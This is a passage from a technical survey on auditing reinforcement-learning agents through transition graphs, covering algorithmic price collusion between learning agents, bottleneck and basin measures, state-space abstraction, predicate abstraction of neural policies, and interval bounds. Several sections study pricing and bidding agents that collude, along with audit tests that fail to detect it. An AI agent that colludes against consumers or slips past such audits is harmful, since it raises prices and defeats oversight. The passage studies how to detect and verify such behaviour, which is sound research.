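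Xu and colleagues argue that regret tests also miss this conduct, but this claim is less certain, and they leave its general form as a conjecture. Colluding bidders do have some regret, but in the simulations it was no higher than that of honest bidders whose bids also vary for reasons the auditor cannot explain. An audit lenient enough to pass those honest bidders would therefore pass the colluding ones too.

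A transition graph would not automatically expose the coordination. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's measures identify paths through a punishment state, and there is no punishment here because the bids in one round do not depend on those in the previous round.

The induced chain could reveal coordination, depending on how the auditor builds the chain. If the state is the last pair of bids, there are four states: (50, 50), (50, 100), (100, 50) and (100, 100). Each has a probability of a quarter in the next round if the policies compete. Under coordination, the two states with equal bids have a probability of a half each, and the other two are unreachable. But an auditor who computes each policy's bid probabilities separately and multiplies them will get a quarter for every state and miss the coordination. To capture it, the auditor has to include the shared signal in the state, which in practice means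 giving both policies the same auction data and comparing their bids.

At that point the auditor hardly needs a graph, because records of both bidders' actual bids contain the same evidence. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, tests on pairs of bidders detected the coordination reliably. Detection is harder in real markets, because honest bidders react to the same events. In 24 days of auction data from the Ethereum blockchain, the researchers found honest pairs so strongly correlated that a test with a 5% false-positive rate would have to ignore correlations below a threshold. That threshold ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 depending on how they cleaned the data, and collecting more data does not lower it.

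## Whether responses in unvisited states reveal a strategy

Researchers disagree about what a frozen policy's actions in off-path states mean. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, read them as a strategy in which firms punish a price cut and then gradually return to cooperation. Others think the agents had so little practice in these states that their responses are close to arbitrary.

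In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's training settings, each agent picks a random price in period t with probability e^(−0.000004·t). In a state that the firms enter only when both pick at random, an agent makes about 25 random tries of each price over a million periods. Half of these tries fall in the first 58,000 periods, when each agent still picks at random about 80% of the time or more. The table entries for such a state therefore reflect some experience, but they mostly record how a price performed against a rival choosing at random.

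### What a return to the old prices proves

The main evidence for punishment comes from an experiment that freezes both firms' policies, forces one firm to undercut for a single period, and records what both do next. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated it with 1,024 pairs of agents, 15 prices and 225 states in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, a paper for a November 2026 conference. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average from about 1.78. Both firms later returned to their old prices in 1,006 pairs (98.2%).

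The researchers then computed the whole transition graph of every pair. Of these pairs, 914 (89.3%) had a single attractor, whose basin contained all 225 states. Such a pair returns to its old prices after any disturbance, because every state leads back to them. The return is therefore not evidence that the firms are reacting to the undercutting.

To see how much of this comes from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same experiment on 1,024 pairs of random tables:

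| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Average share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that return to the old prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of steps to return | 5.14 | 14.08 |

(The 99.2% counts individual trials, with five per pair, while the 98.2% counts pairs.)

The figures for random tables are close to what theory predicts. Two random tables send each state to a successor drawn uniformly from all N states. This produces on average about ½(ln 2N + 0.577) cycles, or 3.3 for N = 225, and two states picked at random share a basin about two thirds of the time. A firm that picks all its responses at random will therefore usually appear to restore cooperation after a price cut. Training makes the return faster and almost certain, but a return rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for random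 tables.

A rule that does punish undercutting, however, can fail the return test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand into the same kind of table, to check that it can represent them. One rule charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and cooperates otherwise. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, it punished for exactly five periods. The other rule uses the firm's own last price to keep track of past undercutting, and never returns to cooperation once it has started punishing.

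Suppose both firms use the forgiving rule, with only a high price H and a low price L. If firm 1 undercuts once, the state is (L, H). Firm 2 then punishes while firm 1 cooperates, which gives (H, L), and the firms take turns punishing each other forever. If both firms use the unforgiving rule, they end up at (L, L). Both pairs punish undercutting, but neither returns to its old prices.

A single basin does not rule out punishment either. In the nine-state collusive graph from the three-price market, every state leads to the same attractor, yet the firms do punish. Enumeration therefore refuted an inference that researchers had drawn from traces, but the shape of the graph does not show whether the pairs punish.

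### Punishment and ordinary price-following

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price wars follow price rises as well as cuts, although punishing a rise does not obviously help deter undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response to a price rise when they forced one firm up to the monopoly price. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and both firms then returned to their old prices.

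This fits poorly with the punishment reading but does not refute it because, as both papers acknowledge, an equilibrium strategy may punish any departure from the expected price, upward or downward.

The opposite pattern is also hard to interpret. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2026) trained 100 pairs of neural-network sellers that lower their prices when the rival cuts and raise them when the rival does. Banerjee interprets this as punishing price cuts and accommodating price rises. But these sellers choose among six moves defined relative to the rival's current price, such as matching it or undercutting it by one step. A seller that always chose "match" would produce the same pattern without having learned to punish.

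Even a firm that cares only about its current profit lowers its price when its rival does. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in this market such a firm lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of its rival's cut, depending on the prices. Banerjee's sellers lowered theirs by about 0.36 per unit after a cut of two price steps and about 0.31 after a cut of three, so the pursuit of current profit could explain the whole response. Banerjee also found that undercutting by three steps loses money once the rival has reacted, which is better evidence for punishment.

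Table-based agents respond much more strongly. In Tran and Yu's preprint, these agents cut their price one period after the deviator does, by 1.3 times as much. Ordinary price-following would explain at most about a third of that cut.

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in the preprint *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, subtracted the profit-maximising response directly, using agents with a coarser table of 21 states. When the rival could see the price cut, price-following accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment. They also tested whether the rest depended on keeping the same partner. The result was inconclusive, and the test as planned had only about an even chance of detecting an effect.

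### Responses to an unfamiliar partner

An agent that had learned a strategy of its own should be able to use it with a new partner. To test this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 random pairings of frozen agents from different training runs. The collusion index, which compares prices, not profits, with the competitive and monopoly levels, fell from 0.669 to 0.134 when averaged over all 225 starting states. The fall was just as large when the two agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

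The agents also failed to cooperate with a scripted partner that permanently punishes undercutting. The partner started at the cooperative price and would have stayed there, but 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods and triggered the punishment. This is better evidence of whether the agents can be deterred than of whether they deter others.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had already found, with 20 prices, that re-paired agents return on average to competitive prices. They attributed this to overfitting: each agent's policy suits only the partner it trained with. The exception was when each agent could see only its own last price. Collusion then survived re-pairing, even though the agents could not see a rival's price cut and so could not punish it.

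Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion here is a convention between two paired agents, not a strategy that either would use with other partners. The re-pairing results support this conclusion, but a punishment that works only between two particular agents can still keep their prices up.

The off-path responses are not pure noise either. The 15 prices are centred halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, so two random tables would have an average index of 0.5. The re-paired agents' index is far lower, at 0.134, so their responses in unfamiliar states tend towards low prices. Early training may explain this. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel calculate in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) that the best reply to a rival that picks among the 15 prices at random is 1.58. That price has an index of 0.24, so an agent that never got past the early stage of training would charge a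 fairly low price.

Results with finer price grids fit this explanation. With the same amount of training, the average index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. The last two figures nearly equal the index for the best reply to a random rival. With 200 prices there are 40,000 states, and the agents may have learned little beyond that reply.

The best support for the strategic reading comes from agents with small tables. Den Boer and colleagues trained agents with two prices and four states, where agents get plenty of practice in every state. In 41% of 1,000 runs, both agents learned win-stay lose-shift, which charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the last period and the low price otherwise. Agents that both follow this rule punish an undercut with one period of low prices, then return to the high price. *Algorithmic and Human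 Collusion* (2025) also reports that the most successful algorithms in a simple market learn this rule.

But 53% of the runs ended in pairs of policies that were not in equilibrium, and both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time across all runs. So even with four states, the firms often charged the high price when their policies were not in equilibrium.

### Whether undercutting pays

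A punishment deters only if undercutting loses money. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a forced one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs. The cut gained 0.035 on average at first, then lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. Tran and Yu call a response enforcement if it is stronger than ordinary price-following and makes the deviation unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. By that standard, the agents enforce high prices.

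Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied a stricter test by computing the best possible deviation. They froze one firm's policy, which leaves the other firm facing a Markov decision process with 225 states, and solved that process exactly. The best policy raised the deviating firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents could not have gained by changing their policy, and only one pair consisted of two such agents. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, the average gain was still 10.4%. They conclude that high prices last because the agents never try the deviations that would be profitable.

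The two standards are compatible because a one-period price cut can lose money even when a longer plan that accounts for the rival's reaction makes money. An authority should choose between them based on whether it expects firms to try occasional discounts or to search for the best response to a known algorithm.

The 17.5% is also relevant to the wider dispute, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated it from off-path responses that they regard as practically untrained. Using these responses is consistent with that view, since a frozen rival will give them whether or not training shaped them, just as the warehouse robot will get stuck in the wrong aisle even if no one trained it to go there. An auditor can use off-path responses to predict what will happen, but needs further evidence to say what purpose they serve.

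Testing only one firm can mislead too. Den Boer and colleagues give an example with two prices, low (L) and high (H), in which both firms charge L only if firm 1 alone charged L in the last period. If firm 1 undercuts, both firms charge L in the next period and then return to H. This lowers firm 1's discounted profit if the discount factor is above 0.27, so the response looks like punishment. But if firm 2 undercuts, firm 1 keeps charging H. Firm 2 could undercut forever and raise its profit from 0.338 to 0.368 per period. An auditor would see this by checking both firms' responses in all four states.

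High prices can arise even where punishment is impossible. In half of the conditions that Arslan and colleagues tested, agents could not see their rival's prices. Agents that kept the same rival still settled on higher prices than agents that changed rivals, although this comparison was not preregistered.

### Bottlenecks without punishment

Eschenbaum and Meylahn interpret a bottleneck in the transition graph as a sign of punishment. But a bottleneck arises whenever only one state outside the attractor leads into it, whatever the prices in that state.

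Take the three-price market with its nine states and replace the punishment state (L, L) with the medium price:

(H, H) → (H, H)

(M, M) → (H, H)

each of the other seven states → (M, M)

This graph has the same shape as the collusive one, with a maximum betweenness of 8. But a firm that undercuts from H to M gains about 0.07 in one period and loses only about 0.03 in the next, when both firms charge M. Undercutting is therefore profitable at any discount factor, and the bottleneck does not deter it. The high-price state can even be the bottleneck when the firms settle on the competitive price. This happens if (L, L) leads to itself, (H, H) leads to (L, L), and every other state leads to (H, H), which again gives a maximum betweenness of 8.

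Eschenbaum and Meylahn do not compare trained agents with random policies in either the main text or the appendix of their draft. The nearest comparison is with their re-paired agents, which kept sizeable bottlenecks at nearly competitive prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn acknowledge, however, that a bottleneck may come from an arbitrary response in a state that the agents rarely met in training.

Simple counting gives an idea of what a random baseline would show. Consider all maps on N states in which one state leads to itself and attracts every other state. The share with exactly one other state leading directly into the attractor is

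(1 − 1/N)^(N−2)

which is 37% for N = 225. The maximum betweenness is then 224, the highest possible value. In another 14% of these maps it is 223. So if someone picked one of these maps at random, there would be about an even chance of a betweenness of 223 or more.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn found the same median, 223, among their most collusive pairs. The comparison is rough because not all of those pairs have a single attractor of this kind. Still, it suggests that their bottlenecks may be no stronger than expected by chance once a single price pair attracts every state.

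Betweenness correlates with collusion, but the correlation may have a different explanation. In a competitive market, a low price is a good reply to almost anything, so many states lead straight to the attractor and no bottleneck forms. The competitive graphs would then be the ones with a distinctive structure. One could test this by comparing each trained pair with random policies that have the same attractor and basin.

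### How much weight a basin deserves

Every audit that reports the size of a basin also has to choose how to count the states in it. In general, the share of a basin B is

share(B) = Σ_{s in B} w(s)

where the weights w(s) add up to 1. For the warehouse robot without the slip, the trap's basin is {4, 5, 6, 7}, and its share depends entirely on the weights:

| Weights | Where the weight falls | Trap's share |
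|---|---|---|
| Every state counts equally | 1/8 on each state | 1/2 |
| Permitted starting states | All on state 1 | 0 |
| Likely disturbances | All on state 4 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the only disturbance is a worker pushing the robot into the wrong aisle. More generally, the auditor can compute the weights for disturbances as

w(s′) = Σ_s μ(s) · D(s′|s)

where μ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s before the disturbance, and D(s′|s) is the probability that the disturbance moves it from s to s′. If the worker is equally likely to push the robot into state 4 or state 8, the trap's share is one half again, this time for a reason that has to do with the warehouse.

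Equal weights are reasonable if the agent may start anywhere, as on Dash's grids, but they suit pricing less well. If two firms have settled on a fixed pair of prices, a price change by one firm can lead to only 28 of the other 224 states, 14 for each firm. The remaining 196 require both firms to change their prices in the same period, so equal weights give seven eighths of the off-path weight to states that neither firm can reach alone.

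Weighting by likely disturbances also favours states in which the agents have had more practice. When each agent picks its price at random 10% of the time, exactly one does so in 18% of periods and both do so in 1%. Late in training, most departures from the usual prices are therefore the kind that a single undercutting firm would cause. The agents' responses to these departures are less likely to be left over from early training than their responses in the rest of the graph.

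These shares apply only once a disturbance has happened, so the auditor also has to estimate how often that is.

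## State spaces too large to enumerate

Two pricing agents with 15 prices and a one-period memory have only 225 joint states, so an auditor can look up every response. In the general definition by Eschenbaum and Meylahn, a state is the list of prices that n firms charged in the last l periods. If each firm has m prices to choose from, there are m^(nl) such lists. For 15 prices, the count grows as follows:

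| Firms | Remembered periods | States | Building time at 2 ms per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 225 | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 50,625 | 1.7 minutes |
| 3 | 1 | 3,375 | 7 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 11,390,625 | 6.3 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 38,443,359,375 | 2.4 years |

The last column uses the speed at which COOL-MC built its largest chain in the 2022 study. Looking up prices in a table would be faster, but that only postpones the problem, because with three firms each additional period multiplies the number of states by 3,375. If the firms also react to ten levels of demand, there are ten times as many states.

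### Short descriptions of very large graphs

Finding the reachable set in a transition graph written out state by state takes time proportional to the number of arrows. But modellers usually write a list of variables and rules for updating them instead. Forty on-off variables with one short rule each fit on a page, yet they describe 2^40 states, or about 1.1 trillion.

Reachability is PSPACE-complete in the length of such a description, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input. This is true even if every state has only one outgoing arrow, because a computer with limited memory is itself such a system. The contents of its memory are the state, and its program determines the next one. A fast general method for reachability would therefore also predict whether any such program ever produces a given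 output. No known method does this in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

This result concerns the worst case, and many models are easier. Building only the states that the policy can reach sometimes helps a lot, as with COOL-MC's taxi, but it hardly helped in collision avoidance, where the agent could reach almost every state.

Symbolic storage replaces the list of states with a rule for recognising them. One common form is the binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the variables. The first of the 40 variables is off in about 550 billion states, but a diagram can describe that whole set with one question. However, a set with no simple pattern can need a diagram almost as large as the list.

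Neural policies seem to be a difficult case. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) tried the symbolic engines of Storm and PRISM on 32 combinations of a planning problem and a small network. These engines finished none of the 32 within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Storm's ordinary engine, which lists states one by one, finished one. The comparison put these tools at a disadvantage because the researchers had to write each network into the model neuron by neuron. They did not test COOL-MC, which queries the network from outside.

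### Merging states without error

If several states behave alike, the auditor can replace them with one. This merging, called lumping, is exact if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy

Σ_{s′ in C} P_π(s, s′) = Σ_{s′ in C} P_π(t, s′)

for every group C. In words, all states in a group must have the same probability of moving to each group. The groups must also respect the auditor's labels, so a trap state cannot share a group with a working state. States that can share a group under these conditions are called bisimilar.

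For the warehouse robot without the slip, four groups are enough to find out whether and when it enters the trap:

{1, 2, 3, 8} → {1, 2, 3, 8}

{7} → {4} → {5, 6} → {5, 6}

The auditor gives up any detail that the labels leave out. These groups no longer show how often the robot loads, for example.

Exact merging is also fragile. If state 3 has a 1% chance of slipping into state 4, it no longer behaves like states 1 and 2. Then state 2, which leads to state 3, no longer behaves like state 1, and state 8 needs its own group too. Only states 5 and 6 can still share a group, so the number of groups rises from four to seven.

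Merging can save much more in pricing. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's definition allows firms to react to only part of the price history. Suppose both firms consider only whether each firm's last price was above or below a threshold. The 225 price pairs form four groups, and all pairs in a group have the same successor. An auditor who knows this rule in advance can build the graph from four queries to each policy.

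Without such knowledge, the auditor usually has to build the whole chain before a program can find the groups. Merging then reduces the computation needed for later calculations but not for building the chain, which was the bottleneck for COOL-MC.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

If the probabilities in a group are close but not equal, the auditor can still merge the states and put a limit on the error. Let P̂(B, C) be the probability that the merged model assigns to moving from group B to group C. Write P_π(s, C) for the true probability of moving from state s into group C, and B(s) for the group that contains s. The error per step is

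ε = max over s of ½ · Σ_C |P_π(s, C) − P̂(B(s), C)|

The probability of reaching a given group within k steps then differs between the two models by at most k·ε, because each step adds at most ε to the difference.

Suppose the robot has the 1% slip but we keep the group {1, 2, 3, 8}. The robot is in state 3 at every third step, so we set the group's probability of moving to state 4 to 1/300. The largest error is in state 3, where the true probability is 0.01, so ε is about 0.0067. Over 60 steps, the bound allows an error of up to 0.4. The actual error from state 1 is about 0.0006, since the merged model gives a probability of 0.1815 and the full chain gives 0.1821. But someone who has not computed the full chain has only the bound, which exceeds 1 after 150 steps and then no longer limits the error.

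No bound of this kind can cover the probability that something eventually happens. If the true probability of a slip is one in a billion and the merged model leaves the slip out, ε is only one in a billion. But the merged model gives a probability of 0 that the robot ever enters the trap, when the correct value is 1.

### False alarms on the eight states

An auditor who can accept false alarms but not missed failures can merge states that behave differently. The merged graph has an arrow from one group to another if at least one state in the first has an arrow to at least one state in the second. Every path in the original graph then has a counterpart in the merged graph. If no path in the merged graph leads to a group containing an unsafe state, the policy is safe within the model.

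Go back to the robot without the slip and merge states 7 and 8, perhaps because the auditor's description records only that the robot is waiting outside the loop. State 8 leads to state 1 and state 7 leads to state 4, so the group has two arrows:

{7, 8} → 1 → 2 → 3 → 1

{7, 8} → 4 → 5 → 6 → 5

The trap now looks reachable from state 8, although a robot that starts there goes to state 1 and never leaves the loop. Giving each of the two arrows a 50% probability would not help, because the true probability of ending in the trap is 1 from state 7 and 0 from state 8. The auditor has to separate the two states again.

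### Predicate abstraction of neural policies

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) groups the states of large problems by predicates, which are conditions such as x ≥ y that are either true or false. States with the same truth values for all the predicates form one abstract state. Ten predicates produce at most 1,024 abstract states, however many original states there are.

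In a small example adapted from theirs, x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and an action that lowers x by 1 is available whenever x ≥ y. The single predicate x ≥ y divides the 36 states into two groups. If x and y are both 1, the action leads to x = 0, so there is an arrow from the group where x ≥ y to the group where x < y. If the network chooses this action only when x > y, then x is still at least as large as y afterward, and the arrow disappears. Abstracting the policy's own graph can therefore prove properties that don't hold for the environment as a whole.

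To decide whether an arrow exists, the program uses a constraint solver to look for a state in the first group where the network picks the action and the action leads to the second group. The solver's constraints must include the network itself, with an either-or condition for every neuron. The auditor therefore needs the network's weights, while COOL-MC needs only its outputs. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists the need for weights among the method's limits, along with the need for a formal model and for predicates chosen by hand.

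The choice of predicates matters a great deal. With too few, each group covers a large range of inputs and the solver's problems become hard. With too many, the number of abstract states explodes. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice:

1. Build the abstract graph from the current predicates, starting with none.
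2. If no path leads to an unsafe state, report that the policy is safe.
3. Otherwise, try to follow the unsafe path through real states.
4. If this succeeds, report the policy as unsafe.
5. If it fails, add predicates that rule out the false path, and start again.

A path can fail in step 3 because the environment does not allow the next move from the state actually reached, or because the network chooses a different action there. In the second case, the program can look for another state in the same group where the network chooses the required action, and add predicates that separate the two states. For the robot's false alarm, it would separate state 8 from state 7 and prove state 8 safe in the next round.

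### How far the proofs scale

In their 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues verified neural network policies with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Listing the reachable states one by one exhausted 4 GB of memory on every problem except Racetrack. Predicate abstraction proved the policies safe on block-stacking problems, and on a sliding-tile puzzle it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states safe. On Racetrack, enumeration took less than a second per policy, but predicate abstraction proved nothing until it had enough predicates to distinguish every state.

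These proofs treated every possible outcome of an action alike, whether it was likely or not. The 2026 conference paper adds probabilities. For each policy, the program computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of failure from the worst permitted starting state, and it finishes when they are within 0.05 of each other. The limits were again 12 hours and 4 GB:

| Problem | Policies | Finished | Finished with a failure probability of at least 0.95 | Longest finished run |
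|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10.6 hours |
| 8 blocks | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8.7 hours |
| Sliding tiles | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2.7 hours |
| Transport | 4 | 0 | – | – |

Ten of the 16 finished audits found a policy that fails almost every time from its worst start. A tester who ran the policy from that start would see it fail within a run or two, but would first have to find the start. The lowest upper bound on a failure rate in the study is 0.19, so the experiments don't show whether the method can establish a rate low enough for an owner to accept.

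The network is often restricted to actions that are possible in the current state, which makes the audit harder. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, by Vinzent and Hoffmann, extended the method to such policies. In the 2026 study, however, the audit did not finish for nine of the 13 policies with this restriction. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, extended the method to policies made of many decision trees instead of a neural network.

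### Graphs estimated from traces

Without a transition model, an auditor can estimate the graph by running the agent and counting its transitions. If the agent moved from state s to state s′ in 30 of 100 recorded visits to s, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.3.

Unlike an abstraction, a graph built from recorded transitions contains only real ones, but it can miss some. The robot slips on 1% of its visits to state 3, so by the 3/n rule for clean test runs, the auditor needs about 300 visits to that state, or 900 steps in the loop, for a 95% chance of recording a slip.

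So if an abstraction contains no path to the trap, the auditor can conclude that the robot is safe from it, but the absence of such a path from a sampled graph proves little. If the auditor also merges states before counting, the sampled graph can include false paths and miss real ones. Records that don't distinguish state 7 from state 8 would produce the same false alarm as before, and the graph could still be missing the rare slip.

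Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, built policy graphs for networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. The position, speed and angle vary continuously, so they described each situation with ten predicates, such as "the pole is falling to the left". They recorded 2,000 runs of up to 200 steps for each network. Some of the possible abstract states never occurred, and for these the program used answers from similar states.

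To test the graphs, the researchers built a second agent that always takes the action the network took most often in the same abstract state. At first this agent often dropped the pole. The researchers suspected that the predicates could not express a leaning but stable pole. After they added two more predicates, the new agents succeeded in 78.2% of runs, compared with 78.7% for the original networks. This test was useful because earlier work had compared explanations from such graphs with sentences written by human experts, which does not show that the explanations match the agent's behaviour. Although the success rates were nearly equal, the graph-based agents failed noticeably more often between about steps 25 and 50. The researchers attribute this to the simplified description of the state, which makes it harder to steady the pole when it is very far from the centre.

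An agent may also have behaviour that ordinary runs never trigger. Sartea, Farinelli and Murari (2019), in *Agent Behavioral Analysis Based on Absorbing Markov Chains*, study malicious software, which often stays harmless until a particular event occurs. Their analyser therefore acts on the software, choosing the actions expected to most reduce the uncertainty in its estimated Markov chain. To recognise a known kind of attack, they compare the probabilities of eventually getting from one state to another rather than single-step probabilities. If a program inserts a pointless step between states A and B, the one-step probability from A to B falls from 1 to 0, but the probability of eventually reaching B is still 1.

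### A purchasing log with 1.6 million events

A company may have far more records than a researcher could produce by running an agent. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, a preprint, analyse a multinational's purchasing log with 251,734 cases and 1,595,923 events, such as recording a delivery or clearing an invoice. They treat the next recorded activity as the action and compare three descriptions of the state:

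| State description | States | State-action pairs | Transitions in pairs with under 200 examples | Transitions in pairs with under 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 42 | 498 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Also item type and invoice-checking rule | 190 | 1,217 | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Also value band and whether a person or a system acted | 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

Dividing the 190 states by five value bands and two kinds of actor could have produced ten times as many, but most of the combinations never occur. Even so, the log's 1.34 million or so transitions give the average pair only about 410 examples under the finest description, compared with about 2,700 under the coarsest.

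Whether it is a problem that 12.5% of transitions are in thin pairs depends on how much precision the auditor needs. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most 1.6 percentage points, which is precise enough for common outcomes. But a one-in-a-thousand outcome has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 examples. Lowering the limit from 1,000 examples to 50 reduces the share of transitions in thin pairs to 1.7%.

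A coarse description groups states so that each group has more data, but this can introduce errors that collecting more data won't correct. If half of the records for the group {7, 8} come from state 7, the estimated probability of moving to state 4 will converge to 0.5, which is wrong for both states. In purchasing, a chain based only on activities would group cheap and expensive orders together even if they follow different routes.

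Even with the most detailed description, the step after a change of approval on certain high-value orders was about as unpredictable as a choice among eight equally likely options. Another variable might explain this, but there were only 1,379 such events to divide further.

Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated an agent that always takes the most common next step. They estimated its policy from the first 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. The agent handed a decision to a person if the state had fewer than 50 examples, the next step was too unpredictable, or the value was too high. At a medium setting, the estimates implied that 67.5% of the agent's own decisions would match the record, and 63.7% did.

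The estimates for whole cases were less accurate. The researchers predicted that 40.4% of cases would finish with no mismatch by the agent, counting every handover as correct, but 49.6% did. Their formula treats the steps of a case as independent, but a case on a common route tends to stay on it. Only 16.1% of cases finished with neither a mismatch nor a handover. A mismatch is not always a mistake, since the agent may have chosen an equally good step that the employees did not take.

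The shares in the table also depend on the employees' behavior, because Pal and Bhattacharya weight each pair by how often it occurs in the log. A new agent that prefers unusual actions would rely much more often on pairs with few observations. If it took an action that no employee had taken in a given state, the log would contain no data for estimating what happens next.

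## Continuous states and neural-network policies

A robot in a real warehouse has a position, a heading and a speed, each of which can take infinitely many values, so no table can list the successor of every state. Rounding each quantity to one of ten values would group the states into a finite number of cells, but a robot described by six quantities would have a million cells, and a humanoid robot described by 67 would have 10^67. Rounding also introduces errors, because two states in the same cell can lead to different cells.

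Instead, the auditor can compute with sets of states. Starting from a region such as "within one metre of the aisle's centre line", a program works out which actions the network could choose anywhere in the region and where those actions could lead. It then repeats the step from the resulting region. The exact region soon has a complicated shape, so the program encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. The box contains every state the agent can reach but may also contain some it cannot, so, as with merged finite states, the auditor may get false alarms but will not miss a failure.

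### Checking a single decision

Tools that check one decision at a time leave out the environment. In the July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues describe such a check in terms of a network, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. For a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, X contains every sensor reading within the noise limits, and Y contains every output that would make the robot drive forward. The policy fails the check if any input in X produces an output in Y.

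A constraint solver can search for such an input. If it finds one, the developer gets a concrete example to debug, but the search time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A faster program computes a box around all possible outputs. If the box does not touch Y, the decision is safe for every input in X. If the box lies entirely inside Y, the decision is unsafe for every input in X. If the box partly overlaps Y, the result is inconclusive, and the program has to split X into smaller regions and try again.

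Marzari and colleagues consider these single-decision tools the most mature. They compared several on small policies for avoiding aircraft collisions, balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and joining a flight formation. Programs that compute bounds scaled better than exact solvers as the number of checks grew.

Finding every input that leads to an unsafe action takes longer. For one aircraft network, an exact method took 106 minutes. An approximate method found 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds, and another found about as much in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

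The survey has no comparable table for behaviour over many steps because the field lacks standard benchmarks for it. Networks with memory are even harder.

### How a loose bound grows

Let x be the robot's distance from the centre line, with negative values on the left. The policy steers back by half the distance, so the next position is x − 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, the true range of x halves at every step.

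Interval arithmetic computes the range of each term separately, then subtracts the ranges as if the terms were independent. The first term lies between −1 and 1 and the second between −0.5 and 0.5, so the result ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. That range includes impossible cases, such as the robot being at 1 but steering as if it were at −1. The range grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it extends to about 58 in both directions. The robot would therefore appear to crash into the shelves, even though it settles on the centre line.

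Splitting the range reduces the error, because x varies less within each piece. With four equal pieces, the program computes a range from −0.75 to 0.75 after one step. If it splits each new range into four, the bound shrinks by a quarter at every step. This requires four calculations per step for one variable, but 4,096 for six.

The program can also keep track of the fact that both terms contain the same x. For the formula above, it can simplify x − 0.5x to 0.5x, which gives the exact range. A neural network doesn't simplify so easily. A common type of neuron outputs max(0, z), which is a bent line. Two such neurons can produce the same steering:

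next x = x − 0.5·max(0, x) + 0.5·max(0, −x)

To keep track of x, the program encloses each bent line between two straight ones. For x between −1 and 1, the second neuron's output is at most (1 − x)/2. The first neuron's output is at least 0 and also at least x, and the program has to choose one of these as its lower line. If it chooses 0, then

next x ≤ x + 0.25·(1 − x) = 0.75x + 0.25 ≤ 1

If it chooses x, then

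next x ≤ 0.5x + 0.25·(1 − x) = 0.25x + 0.25 ≤ 0.5

The second choice gives the exact limit. By symmetry, the same limits apply on the left:

| Method | Bound after 1 step | Bound after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Independent intervals | 1.5 | 58 |
| Four pieces at every step | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Straight lines, poor choice | 1 | 1 |
| Straight lines, good choice | 0.5 | 0.001 |

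In larger networks, some error usually remains even when the lines are well chosen. A neuron causes no error if its input is always positive or always negative within a region, so splitting regions also makes the lines more accurate. Modern tools combine well-chosen lines with splitting, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially. Marzari and colleagues note that in the closed loop of policy and environment, the bounds also become looser with every step.

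A tight bound can make a long calculation unnecessary. If the program shows that every state between −1 and 1 leads to a state between −0.75 and 0.75, the robot can never leave the original range, so checking one step is enough to prove safety for all future steps.

### Regions with uncertain probabilities

Boxes alone do not show how likely a failure is. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) addresses this for networks that choose actions probabilistically. It divides the continuous state space into regions and treats each region as a state of a finite model, called an interval Markov decision process. Within a region, the network's probability for an action varies from point to point, so the model stores an interval that covers all of its values.

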